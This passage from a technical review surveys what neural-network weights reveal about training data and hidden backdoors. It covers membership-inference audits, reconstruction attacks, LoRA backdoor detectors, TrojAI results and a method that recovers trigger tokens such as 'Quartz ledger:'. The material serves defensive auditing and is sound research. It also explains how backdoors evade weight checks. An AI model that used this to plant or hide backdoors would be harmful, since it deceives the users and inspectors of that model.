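3. Fit one bell curve to the models that have seen the record and another to those that have not.
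4. Calculate how much more likely the audited model's value is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose the audited model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, or log-odds of about 5. For an unusual photograph, the log-odds might average 6 among models trained on it and 2 among the others, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 5 is then about 55 times more likely if the audited model was trained on the photograph. For an ordinary photograph, the averages might be 5.2 and 5.0. The ratio is then about 1, so the 99.3% probability is almost no evidence of whether the model was trained on it.

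Test accuracy does not show how many records are exposed in this way. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with a standard recipe to networks trained with one that does more to prevent overfitting. Average test accuracy was 93.6% for the standard networks and 94.1% for the others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training photographs for the standard networks but only 2.7% for the others. The standard networks were far more confident on their training photographs than on new ones, with an average test loss 71 times their training loss, compared with 1.9 times for the others.

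The generalisation gap can also be a misleading guide to leakage. Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a gap of 10 percentage points and an ImageNet network with a gap of 35. At very low false-positive rates, the attack worked better on the CIFAR-10 network.

LiRA takes a lot of compute because each comparison model needs about as much training as the audited one. Carlini and colleagues used 256 comparison models for most datasets. Training that many small image classifiers, at six minutes each, takes about 26 hours. For a large language model, researchers often consider training even one comparison model impractical, according to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025).

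### Spectra and attack success in 88 networks

Preen and Smith are interested in trusted research environments, secure facilities for analysing sensitive data. Before a model can leave one, its owners have to show that it does not disclose information about the people in its training data.

They trained 44 plain fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 rows with 180 numerical features and ten classes. Each set of 44 covered every combination of 11 designs, two learning rates and two levels of weight decay. The designs had one to eight hidden layers of 512 to 4,096 units, and each network trained for 100 passes through the data.

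They then ran LiRA with 64 comparison models and measured its success in two ways. The AUC summarises the attack's success over all thresholds. The true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate is the share of training records an attacker could identify with very few false alarms. This second measure is closer to the real privacy risk. The table shows how both correlate with four spectral measures and with ordinary accuracy figures.

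| Measure | Attack AUC, CIFAR-10 | Attack AUC, Volkert | Few false alarms, CIFAR-10 | Few false alarms, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.08 | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log alpha-norm | −0.50 | +0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.55 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Stable rank | +0.87 | +0.60 | +0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalisation gap | +0.68 | +0.54 | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | +0.77 | +0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

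Stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions a layer uses, correlated more strongly with the attack's AUC than the generalisation gap did on both datasets. With only 44 networks, the difference on Volkert (0.60 against 0.54) could easily be due to chance. In a linear regression on Volkert, the gap explained more of the variance in AUC than the logarithm of stable rank did (38% against 32%). The two together explained 62% on Volkert and 82% on CIFAR-10, so stable rank adds information that the gap doesn't contain. Alpha had almost no correlation with AUC on CIFAR-10 but a fairly strong one on Volkert.

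When the attack had to avoid false alarms, stable rank was useless on CIFAR-10, and its correlation changed sign on Volkert. The log alpha-norm was the most consistent measure, but it explained only 16% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 7% on Volkert. Adding the generalisation gap raised these figures to 19% and 16%. Some of the remaining variance may be due to chance. In Jebreel and colleagues' experiment, LiRA's success rate was 2.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across networks trained with the same recipe.

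The log alpha-norm also correlates negatively with leakage, so networks with smaller values leaked more, although under HT-SR, smaller values indicate better quality. A user who picks a model for its low log alpha-norm might therefore get one that exposes more records.

### Flagging high-risk models

A facility with many models to check might use a measure that takes little compute to decide which ones need a full audit. To test this, Preen and Smith counted a network as high-risk if LiRA identified more than 1.5% of its training records, 15 times the rate expected from guessing, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The AUCs below show how well each measure separated high-risk networks from the rest.

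| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Log alpha-norm | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Stable rank | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Log alpha-norm and gap combined | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Alpha was the most consistent single measure, and its AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.77 when the researchers moved the cutoff to 10 or 20 times the guessing rate. It would still rank a high-risk network below a safer one about a quarter of the time. Stable rank, the best predictor of overall success, did worse than guessing on Volkert.

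Combining the log alpha-norm with the gap made the results more consistent across the datasets. But at all three cutoffs on both datasets, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two measures alone. It also requires training and test accuracy, so it no longer relies only on the weights.

### Does stable rank measure anything besides size?

Preen and Smith say that stable rank seems to work mainly as a proxy for model capacity in their experiment, because larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank. For an untrained square layer with n units and random weights of variance σ², the squared Frobenius norm is about n²σ² and the squared spectral norm is about 4nσ². The stable rank is therefore about n/4, which is 128 for a layer with 512 units and 1,024 for one with 4,096. Training changes these values, but the larger layer starts with a much higher stable rank.

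The other correlations fit this explanation. Stable rank correlated with test accuracy at 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on Volkert. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy also predicted the attack's AUC better than the gap did. The larger networks may have both classified better and memorised more. If so, a user could learn about as much from the number of units in each layer, without computing a spectrum.

Comparing networks of equal width would be a better test. Sixteen of the 44 networks on each dataset have hidden layers of 1,024 units, but Preen and Smith do not report correlations for them separately. Pooling networks of different sizes can also hide or reverse a trend, as it did with depth in the 2020 contest models.

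The study has other limits, most of which Preen and Smith acknowledge. It covers one image dataset, one tabular dataset and one attack, and none of the networks has convolutional or attention layers. The researchers also did not test their fitted predictors on networks or datasets left out of the fit. The study therefore provides no evidence that the same measures would work on a ResNet or a language model.

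### Cheaper audits that use the training data

Staff at a secure facility normally have the training data, so they don't need a method that uses only weights. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) estimates LiRA's success from the audited model's losses on its training and test data. The method sets a loss threshold that only 0.1% of training records exceed, then measures the share of test records above it. A large share suggests that the model has memorised difficult training records, because some of these would otherwise have high losses too.

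Across ten image-classifier designs and four datasets, this share explained 94% of the variance in LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 68% for the gap between training and test accuracy. Predictions based on the share were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The error was 3.8 points when Dodd and colleagues left the predicted designs out of the fit, and 6.4 when they left out whole datasets. For GPT-2 models, whose losses have no such heavy tail, they used the AUC of the simple loss attack instead.

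This is much better evidence than Preen and Smith have for spectra, but the method doesn't work for someone who has downloaded a model without its training data. It also doesn't identify which records are exposed. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) proposes a score for each record that needs only one trained model, but the user has to run the records through that model.

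Even LiRA is unreliable for identifying individual training records. Jebreel and colleagues ran it 12 times at a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, with a different random seed each time. It flagged 4,833 training photographs at least once, but only 367 of them in every run.

### Memorisation and the curvature of the loss

Other researchers look for memorisation in the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss changes when the weights or the input change slightly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) uses curvature to find the parts of a weight matrix that a language model needs to recite its training text. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but those changes differ from passage to passage. When averaged over many passages, the loss is therefore fairly flat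 in the directions used for memorisation and remains curved in the directions that many inputs share.

The researchers estimated this average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text and removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They tested the edited model on passages that the original had almost always recited exactly. For comparison, they also tried removing small singular values, a method that requires no text.

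| Version of the 7B model | Exact recitation of training passages | Exact recitation of historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flattest directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

(Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.)

The data-free edit did almost as well as the curvature method on this model, but on a smaller one it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, while the curvature method left 27.7%. Alpha describes only the largest eigenvalues, so it could miss memorisation that depends on the small ones.

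However, neither edit can detect whether a model has memorised text. Every weight matrix has small singular values, so finding them does not indicate memorisation, and the researchers chose which layers to edit using passages they already knew the model had memorised. The curvature edit also removed more than memorised text, since scores on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to between 66% and 74% of their original level.

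Memorisation may also be too spread out to locate in this way. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that when different pruning methods were applied to image generators, they selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorised picture. After pruning, small changes to the numerical form of the prompt could still make the generator reproduce the picture.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the input picture instead of the weights. They trained six image generators on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures. The loss on validation pictures kept falling throughout training, even as five of the six models came to generate only copies of training pictures. The curvature on validation pictures reached a minimum and then rose once copying was heavy. A developer could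 use this minimum as a signal to stop training, but measuring it requires validation pictures. Curvature also did not predict which pictures a model would copy most often.

### Recovering training data from the weights

*WARP* (2026) estimates what share of a model's training data came from each source by comparing the model's weights with a reference checkpoint. The average error in each share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small, two older language models. Such an estimate could reveal that a developer used medical text, but not whether a particular patient's record was in it.

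Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training records. In some simple networks, the final weights satisfy equations that also contain the training examples, so an attacker can search for inputs that solve them. According to *Data Reconstruction* (2026), this has worked for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes recovering 100 CIFAR-10 images from a two-layer network. The network's last layer had about 1.2 million weights, four for every pixel value in the training set. The attack also used that layer's starting weights, which developers do not normally publish.

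Fine-tuned models may be easier targets, because an attacker can often download the base model and compute the weight difference. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) starts from this difference, but assumes that the training examples, as vectors, all have the same length (norm). *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the data, not even the number of examples. The real training set always solves the attack's equations, but other sets may solve them too, so such an attacker needs independent evidence that a recovered record is real.

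## Can the weights show a hidden backdoor?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. An inspector who has only the weights can try to classify the model as clean or backdoored, or to recover the trigger itself. Researchers have done both almost without error on small models in controlled experiments. Classification has been much less reliable on larger models, and there is almost no evidence yet about recovering triggers from them.

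### Why clean accuracy does not change

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which is what an ordinary test measures. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion weights, so that it would label prompts as either harmless or attempts to hijack an AI system. An adapter trained on clean data and a backdoored one each labelled 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly. But when Lelle added the trigger to the 60 hijacking attempts in the test set, the backdoored adapter labelled all of them harmless.

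The adapter can learn both to judge prompts by their content and to follow the attacker's rule, because the two conflict only when the trigger is present. The test set contains no triggers. Even if learning the extra rule lowered accuracy slightly, the user would be unlikely to notice, because accuracy measured on 116 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

The same weight matrices store both the model's normal behaviour and the backdoor, so an inspector may notice the backdoor if learning it changes the weights in a way that ordinary fine-tuning does not.

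### Twenty numbers from each adapter

LoRA adapters are convenient to inspect because the file contains the weight difference itself. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for backdoored adapters. It uses the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer. For each matrix, it computes five statistics from the weight difference ΔW, which has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The last column of the table gives their values for the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal.

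| Statistic | Formula | Value for the 3-and-1 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σ σⱼ²) | 3.16 |
| Energy share | σ₁ / Σ σⱼ | 0.75 |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σⱼ | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis | Average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance | 2.0 |

The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm measure the size of the change. The energy share and entropy measure how concentrated it is in one direction. A rank-16 adapter has 16 singular values. If they were all equal, the energy share would be 1/16 (about 0.06) and the entropy would be ln 16 (about 2.77). If one dominated, the energy share would approach 1 and the entropy 0. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest.

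Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to concentrate weight changes in fewer directions than ordinary tasks do, because a backdoor usually links one trigger to one simple response.

Computing the singular values takes little work, even though ΔW may have millions of entries, because an adapter stores ΔW as the product BA of two thin matrices. The detector factors B into Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ into Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ do not change the lengths of vectors. The matrix R₁R₂ᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW, but is only 16 × 16 for an adapter of rank 16. Computing the kurtosis still requires the full ΔW.

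Five statistics for four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. The detector subtracts from each number its average over the training adapters and divides by its standard deviation. It then combines the results by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

Here x₁ to x₂₀ are the standardised statistics. Fitting sets the coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ and b so that scores are close to 1 for backdoored adapters and close to 0 for clean ones.

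### Perfect separation and its limits

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, using 80% of these to fit the coefficients and the rest to set the threshold. The clean adapters came from eight datasets, including school mathematics, programming and question answering. The poisoned ones had either a rare token or a short phrase as the trigger.

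They then tested each detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

No single statistic could have done this reliably. The table shows how well each one separated the calibration adapters on its own, as an AUC averaged over the four matrices. The calculation treats either high or low values of a statistic as the sign of a backdoor, whichever works better, so the AUC cannot fall below 0.5.

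| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The measures of concentration did better than the measures of size, as the researchers had expected. But the best statistic differed between models, as did the matrices the detector relied on most. A user therefore cannot apply a detector trained on one model's adapters to another model without first collecting or training hundreds of labelled adapters for the new model.

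The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean adapters would produce nearly 600 false alarms. By the same calculation, the detector could miss up to about 6% of poisoned adapters.

That estimate applies only to adapters like those in the test, which had the same two types of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration adapters. The detector has therefore succeeded on new adapters but has not been tested on new kinds of backdoor. The paper names the datasets used to train the clean adapters but not those used for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower set of tasks, the detector may partly have learned to recognise those tasks.

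The choice of layer matters too. In the main experiments, the researchers applied both LoRA and the detector at layer 21. When they varied the layer, a combined measure of separability fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. A downloaded adapter may change every layer, and its user would not know which to check.

### The decline on a larger model

Lelle tested simpler statistics on adapters that change seven matrices in every layer. Qwen 1.5B has 28 layers, so each adapter contains 196 weight differences. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of each difference and divided it by √(rows × columns) to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The standard deviation of these norms within an adapter was the best of 19 candidate measures. Its values in the table are in millionths.

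| Base model and adapter rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Clean range | Poisoned range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 30 | 102.4–105.2 | 106.2–111.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 3 | 77.5–81.3 | 82.9–85.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 3 | 125.5–128.1 | 130.4–134.3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 19 | 57.8–63.2 | 57.3–64.2 | 0.65 |

The separation on the 1.5B model is less secure than an AUC of 1.00 suggests. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean values, which guaranteed no false alarms among those four. If clean adapters are random draws from one distribution, a fifth clean adapter has a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold. The gap between the clean and poisoned ranges (1.0) is also smaller than the spread of the clean adapters (2.8).

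On the 7B model, the ranges overlap almost completely. Some of the backdoors in this group rarely worked, which would make them harder to detect, but three poisoned adapters whose backdoors worked 96% of the time on average also had the same mean value on the measure as the clean adapters. None of the 19 measures had an AUC above 0.70.

Lelle traces the failure to the random seed. Poisoning raised the measure by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation on the 7B model. Adapters trained with one seed had values between 57.3 and 60.0, and those trained with another had values between 62.3 and 64.2, whether or not they were poisoned. An inspector who could train a clean adapter with the attacker's seed and data might still see a difference, but a user who downloads an adapter has neither the seed nor the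 data.

The comparison covers only two sizes of one model family, one task and one trigger, so it does not show how detection changes with size in general. Lelle also tested each measure separately. A classifier that combines many measures, like the one with 20 statistics, might do better on a 7B model.

The thresholds did not work for other adapters, even on the 1.5B model. The threshold for rank 16 would miss every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flag every clean adapter of rank 32. This is easy to correct because an adapter's configuration file normally states its rank. Changing the model family is a harder problem. On Llama 3.2 1B, the measure that worked best on Qwen had an AUC of only 0.56, while four others, including the average norm, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A measure unrelated to backdoors would give the three poisoned adapters the highest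 values by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried 19 measures, so the perfect separation needs to be confirmed in a larger test. A second detector, which runs the model on a set of phrases, still worked on both other base models without a new threshold.

The two LoRA studies also differ on how a backdoor changes the weights. Norms were the best measures in Lelle's experiments and the worst in those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The choice of clean adapters may explain much of this. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters all learned the same task with the same settings, so a small increase in norm was visible. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, and differences between tasks probably hid such an increase. Lelle's conclusion that backdoors do not concentrate the change in a few directions is too strong, because entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters and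 separated them from the clean ones with an AUC of 0.92 in one type of module.

### Classifiers trained on the weights themselves

The uncertainty about which statistics to use is one reason to let a classifier choose from the weights directly. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a weighted sum of a network's own weights could separate clean models from backdoored ones. They had large sets of labelled models with the same design, and proceeded as follows:

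1. Subtract the weights of the pretrained model from which the others were fine-tuned, and put all the matrices on the same scale.
2. Train a small classifier on each matrix, and keep the 25 matrices that best separate models left out of the training.
3. Within those matrices, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose AUCs are furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

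In one set of image classifiers, the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a detector based on them did no better than chance. A detector that used each matrix's norm separately reached 64% accuracy, because the pattern of norms across matrices held information that the average lost.

The method compares the same weight in different networks, which makes sense only if that weight has the same role in each. This is usually true of networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model, but it isn't true of networks trained from different random initial weights, because their hidden units end up in an arbitrary order. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves many entries in a network's matrices without changing its outputs.

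To deal with this, Huster and colleagues sorted the entries of each matrix by size. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Sorting discards the positions of the weights but keeps their values. The next table shows how sorting affects the AUC.

| Network and task | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
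| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped with networks that started from random weights but hurt with those that started from the same pretrained model, where the positions carry useful information. An inspector therefore needs to know how a model's training started before deciding whether to sort. The method also needs many labelled example models of the same design, which a user with one downloaded model rarely has.

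### What the TrojAI programme found

Most of the models in these tests came from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its organisers trained thousands of clean and backdoored networks and gave research teams a labelled sample in each round. The teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results and conclusions of the whole programme.

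Another team, which included Michael Mahoney, computed norms, stable ranks, eigenvalues and other statistics for each layer and trained a classifier on them. The table compares this classifier's AUCs with those of the linear weight classifier and the best competing detector.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Best competitor of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
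| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in most rounds but failed badly in one of the two object detection rounds. It was also inconsistent on malware detection, where the classifier based on weight statistics scored 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in a third. Good results on a task therefore did not guarantee good results on a later version of it.

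The main advantage of weight analysis was its speed. Analysing all the models in a round usually took 9 to 50 minutes, although the object detection round took 34 hours. The programme's other main approach, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger by running the model and takes much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider weight analysis arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew.

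They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models for which the inspector has a reference set, and is much less effective on large, complex ones. In an experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as the networks became larger. Their explanation is that a small network must change some weights noticeably to store a backdoor, while a large one can spread it over many tiny changes. Backdoors should be hardest to detect in a large network trained on a simple task, because it has the most spare capacity.

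The experiment does not prove this explanation. Larger models also give the classifier more features, so it needs more models to train on to avoid overfitting. If the number of training models is fixed, detection could get worse even if backdoors were no better hidden. Either explanation leaves a user with much the same difficulty, because producing labelled collections of large models takes a great deal of computation.

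Several other findings from the programme make a high AUC harder to rely on. Detectors easily overfitted the models of one round, and many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Adapting a method from images to text took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues also warn that pruning weights or storing them with fewer bits can imitate or hide the marks of a backdoor. Many downloadable models have gone through one of these steps.

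False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have what the programme calls natural trojans. These are learned shortcuts, such as the cow classifier's reliance on grass, that an attacker could exploit in the same way as a planted trigger. When a detector flags a clean model because of such a shortcut, the weakness is real even though nobody planted it.

### How a weight difference can reveal the trigger

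If a classifier assigns an adapter a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor, the user still does not know what the backdoor does or how to confirm that it exists. A recovered trigger is better evidence because the user can test it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made a little progress on this by translating the strongest direction of a weight difference into a list of tokens. The text that the backdoor produces never appeared among the top 20 tokens in clean adapters, while a piece of it appeared at rank 4.75 on average in the most heavily poisoned ones. But this text is the backdoor's response, not its trigger, and it was almost never visible in the most lightly poisoned adapters.

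Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger itself. The inspector needs the suspect model, its base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. The inspector doesn't need poisoned examples or have to run the suspect model.

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. In one backdoored model, the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:". When a prompt starts with it, the model gives whatever answer the user suggests, here Quito. The model's software splits the phrase into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

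Khilar reasons that a model can respond to these tokens only if some of its early layers treat them differently from before. Fine-tuning should therefore have changed how certain weight matrices act on them. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measures this change as a salience:

salience(k) = average length of ΔW xₖ

Here xₖ is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches the layer. The average is taken over the matrices in the layer that receive this list directly, separately for attention matrices and the others. Suppose ΔW has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A token represented by (1, 0) then has a salience of 3, and one represented by (0, 1) has a salience of 1, which means fine-tuning has changed how the layer processes the first token more than the second.

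A token's representation changes as it passes through the network, so Khilar needs a separate xₖ for each layer. To get it, Khilar runs the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the inspector can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base model.

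### Why the scores have to be standardised

A token can have a high salience for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. Fine-tuning a given base model tends to change the same directions, whatever the task, and tokens that lie along those directions always score highly. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, the correlation between their saliences was 0.78, so about 61% of the variation in one model's scores (0.78²) was predictable from the other's.

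The useful question is whether a token's salience is unusually high for that token. Khilar computes the salience of every token for all pairs of clean models, which gives each token its own mean and standard deviation, and then converts the suspect's scores:

z(k) = (salience(k) − clean mean for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose "the" has a salience of 3.0 in the suspect model, and its clean mean is 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The salience of "ledger" is 1.0, and its clean mean is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" ranks higher by raw salience, but "ledger" ranks higher after standardising, with a z of 6 compared with 0.5.

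Khilar takes each token's highest z over several early layers, removes punctuation and very short fragments, and reports the top-ranked token. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, that token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152. An inspector could then try phrases containing that word to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Earlier versions of the method sometimes worked without standardising, although Khilar writes that it recovers nothing without it. In the matrices outside the attention modules, raw salience found a trigger token in 11 of 12 backdoored versions of SmolLM2, a small language model, and in all three of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but failed on all three versions of GPT-2-medium and all three of Pythia-410m. Standardised scores from the same matrices succeeded in every test on all four models, so standardising helps the method work across model families. It was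 not enough in the attention matrices, where standardised scores succeeded on GPT-2-medium but failed on every version of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-410m. Khilar's final method therefore examines both types of matrix.

### Fourteen recoveries out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to backdoored models with new triggers. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Guessing would almost certainly have failed on every model. The method also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves them out of the total because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

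The 14 models contain only six triggers, because Khilar trained several models with each trigger from different seeds. All six are two-word phrases followed by a colon, and all the backdoors produce the same behaviour. The largest of the 14 has about half a billion weights. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only raw salience, not the standardised method, and the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th.

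To make the task harder, Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but are always followed by honest answers. If the method only detected unusual phrases, it should sometimes have returned a word that appears only in the decoys, such as "tally". It never did in the 14 tests.

The decoys do not fully rule out this explanation, though, because they repeat words from the trigger. "Ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" occurs in only one. A development experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" suggests that exposure to a phrase has a large effect by itself. By raw salience relative to the base model, the token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in an honest twin and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. If the twin had seen the same phrases,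 as its name suggests, most of the rise came from seeing them and not from the backdoor.

A user should therefore treat the top token as a lead to test. The method will always rank some token first, and the training data for many harmless fine-tuned models will repeat some distinctive phrase, such as a company name or a standard heading.

The highest z can help to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flags a model if its highest z exceeds the largest value found in clean models that were not part of the comparison set. With the original scores, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected all the backdoored models in that test. Zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a true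 false-positive rate of up to about 39%.

### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

The high scores do not show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts with the trigger. The changes that reveal the trigger are therefore correlated with the backdoor but are not the mechanism that produces the behaviour. To stop the backdoors in three models, Khilar had to reset all the weights in the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively, and resetting any four neighbouring layers was not enough. The mechanism seems to have several redundant copies.

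The weights can also keep a trace of a backdoor that no longer works. In one Qwen model, the method still returned a trigger token at rank 1 after the backdoor had stopped working. Correctly recovering a trigger token therefore does not show that the model is still dangerous.

Lelle also found that the largest changes were not the most important ones. In the backdoored adapters for the 1.5B model, the norms had grown most in one type of matrix. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter and replaced that matrix type's outputs in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter. At best, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10%. Doing the same for another type, whose norms had grown less, reduced it to 3%.

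The recovered token is still useful for defence. In six of Khilar's development models, deleting it from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% without lowering clean accuracy. By contrast, after one pass of retraining on clean data, the backdoors in 17 models still worked 99% of the time on average.

In all these results, the attackers did not take the inspection method into account. An attacker who knows which statistic the inspector uses can defeat the method. Khilar also cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues, and by others, that if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are backdoors that no efficient check can find.

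## Can a language model read another network's weights and find the fault?

Most detectors described so far compute statistics that a researcher chose in advance. A language model could instead choose a check to suit each network and describe its findings in words. Several groups tested this in October and November 2026. Some printed the weights as text in a prompt, one trained a language model to take weights directly as input, and others gave the model the weight files and tools for calculation.

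Much of the interest began with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout. They call reading and editing weights in this way, without a training algorithm, weight-space programming. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objects that the prompt labelled the network's inputs, for example as "moving objects". A person could recognise at least three of the four games tested from a map of the size of the first-layer weights, which takes three lines of code to produce. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some of the results rest on only three or four correct answers.

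### Reading the weights or recognising the dataset

A correct answer can also come from memory. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as text and no tools, and asked what each classifier had learned. Claude correctly named the dataset CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence, and it found a real pattern in the last layer that separates the vehicle classes from the animal classes.

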